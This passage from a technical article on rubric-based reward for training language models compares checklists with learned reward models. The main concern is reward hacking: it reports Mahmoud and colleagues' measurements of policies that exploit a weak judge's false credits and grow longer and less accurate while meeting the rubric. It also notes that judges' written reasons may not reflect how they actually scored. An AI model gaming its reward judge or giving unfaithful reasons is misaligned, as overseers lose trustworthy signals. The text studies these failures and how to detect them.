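| InFoBench (%) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate, %) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate, %) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists did best on the first three tests, which measure whether an answer follows explicit instructions. Skywork did best on the last two, where a judge picks the better answer overall, and its lead on AlpacaEval was large. The checklists' advantage can't come entirely from the 72-billion-parameter judge, because the same judge without a checklist reached only 70.3% on FollowBench. Both reward models are old, though, and a newer one such as Skywork V2 might do better.

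On RewardBench, the checklist scores ranked answers less accurately than the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in every category where both have reported figures. On safety, their accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. This is another case where benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of training results. The gap on safety also means that checklists like these can't replace separate safety training.

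Gunjal and colleagues report larger gains, but none of their baselines is a reward model trained on preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. A policy trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge also had a reference answer. A policy trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, but only 32.0% if the rubric writer had no reference answer, so much of the gain came from the expert knowledge in the reference. The comparison also favours the rubric method, because HealthBench itself grades with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. Gains of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions are more reassuring, because those questions have fixed answers.

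### Judges that reason before they score

Some judge models write their own criteria. They list the principles that matter for the prompt, compare the answer with each one, and then give a score or a preference. Gunjal and colleagues cite several, including RM-R1 and J1. These models suit prompts that have no prepared rubric, and an overseer can read their reasoning.

A judge's written reasons may not be what determined its score. Developers commonly train these judges by rewarding verdicts that match known preferences. A judge that picks the right answer for its length but praises its accuracy earns the same reward as one that checked the facts. Yan and Hewitt found a similar gap between reasoning and behaviour in policies.

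An overseer can test a judge's stated reason with the counterfactual edits described earlier. If the judge says it based a score on the citations, for example, the overseer can delete them and ask for a new score. Until a judge has passed many such tests, its explanations are useful as hypotheses about why it gave a score.

### A learned judge can still be exploited

Even when people write the criteria, the judge that applies them is a neural network with errors of its own. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a policy exploits those errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with one judge supplying the reward, and had a panel of three stronger models check that judge's verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met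 and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of what the policy appeared to learn that the panel considered wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medicine and between 19% and 28% on science. A better judge helps a lot but does not eliminate these errors.

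An audit before training would have made the weaker judge look much safer. On the starting model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel on 82.9% of verdicts and wrongly gave credit in only 10.3%. Training then concentrated on the criteria where credit was easiest to get.

Three kinds of mistake account for almost equal shares of the 53,447 false credits. The bicarbonate rubric can illustrate them:

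- The judge accepts part of a criterion. An answer recommends 150 mEq but doesn't say over how many hours.
- The judge fills in something the answer never stated. An answer gives the figure of 780 mEq, and the judge assumes it used the correct formula.
- The judge accepts a related point. An answer warns about the dangers of acidosis, and the judge credits it with warning about overcorrection.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria into single statements, as the checklist method already aims to do, should reduce the first kind. Splitting won't stop a judge from favoring particular words or self-praise, the faults that Wang and colleagues planted in their experiments on rubric training.

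### What the rubric leaves out

A policy can also get worse while genuinely satisfying a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to its starting model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

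The rubrics probably encouraged this. Criteria requiring something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those checking for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became longer and contained more false claims. The team hasn't yet trained with rebalanced rubrics, so the link remains a correlation. But the incentive is clear in the bicarbonate example, where no criterion deducts points for ten extra paragraphs or an invented drug interaction.

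To write a criterion against bad content, somebody has to foresee the fault. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that language models are bad at guessing which mistakes a policy will make. The checklist team found one such mistake only by training. Their early policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so the team had to add a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly.

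*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so the comparison stays fair, but a fixed template no longer reliably earns a reward. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria that are missing from the full rubric.

### Correcting and checking a written standard

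Defenders of written criteria can accept all of this and reply that faults in written criteria are much easier to find and fix. In an example from Mu and colleagues, some annotators favoured answers to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no help to users elsewhere. In a learned scorer, that preference would be one influence among billions of parameters, and removing it could require new labels. An overseer could remove it from a rubric in a minute by changing a line of text, and the change would apply to every later answer.

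Separate verdicts also let a second judge check the first one criterion by criterion. If the two disagree about whether an answer states the dose, a person can settle it by reading one sentence, which is much easier than deciding whether an answer deserves 6 or 7 out of 10. But a second judge may share the first one's faults, as the similar mistakes of Mahmoud's two judges suggest. Both judges also need to score the same answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a test of a rubric-trained policy with a second judge as "directionally consistent but inconclusive", because the answers had changed along with the judge.

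A written rubric makes another test possible, because the overseer can put it in the policy's prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how probable the same answers would be without it:

gap = average per token of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own score kept rising until about the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. The test needs no outside judge, but it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so a policy that has learned a bad rubric will also pass.

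The reply is a convincing case for written criteria over unwritten ones wherever people can say what they want. It doesn't show that written criteria are safe to optimise without limit. They remain a proxy reward, so an overseer still needs held-out prompts, independent judges and human spot checks.

### Keeping a learned scorer for what nobody can specify

A learned scorer remains the better choice when people recognise quality but can't describe it. A condolence letter can name the dead person, offer help and avoid clichés, and still sound cold. Editors may agree that one draft is better without agreeing on a rule that explains why, and their comparisons can capture a judgment that their criteria miss. Mu and colleagues expect rules to work less well for tasks such as essays, and suggest combining them with human preferences. Skywork's large lead on AlpacaEval also supports using a learned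 scorer here, although some of it may come from style that both the reward model and the judge score highly.

Developers can combine a rule with a learned score in three ways. Let v(x, y) be 1 if the answer breaks the rule and 0 otherwise:

sum: r(x, y) − w × v(x, y)

veto: r(x, y) if v(x, y) = 0, and a fixed minimum reward if v(x, y) = 1

constraint: maximise the average of r, minus the KL penalty, subject to: average of v ≤ limit

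The simplest way to combine a score based on written criteria with a learned score is to add them, which lets a strong answer outweigh a minor fault. But the right weight depends on the scale of the learned score, which can change whenever someone retrains the scorer. Mu and colleagues found that weights set by hand generally caused more refusals of safe requests than fitted weights did. Adding a reward can also weaken the effect of an existing one, and OpenAI suspected that the signal from users' thumbs ratings did this in GPT-4o.

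A veto suits faults that should never be excused, however appealing the answer is, such as the full bicarbonate dose. Its drawback is that one wrong verdict is enough to reject a good answer. With GRPO, the policy also learns nothing from a prompt if every answer in the group breaks the rule.

With a constraint, developers set the acceptable rate of violations and the training program finds the penalty, as in the constrained training described earlier. This suits faults that are tolerable if rare, such as needless apologies. Because the constraint controls only the average rate, the violations can all occur on one kind of prompt.

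To compare the three, suppose 99% of the reference model's answers are safe and score 3, and 1% are dangerous and score 8. The table gives the share of dangerous answers from the ideal policy at beta = 1. The sum subtracts 3 points, and the constraint allows 0.1% of answers to break the rule. In the last column, the judge always misses one kind of dangerous answer, which makes up a tenth of the reference model's dangerous answers.

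| Combination | Perfect judge (%) | Judge with a blind spot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score only | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Sum | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| Constraint | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| Veto | 0.0 | 13.0 |

With a perfect judge, the constraint reaches its limit by raising the penalty to about 7.3 points. When the judge has the blind spot, the veto and the constraint perform almost equally badly, though both appear to work according to the judge's count. Almost all the remaining dangerous answers have passed the rule and have high learned scores, so human readers should check answers of that kind first.
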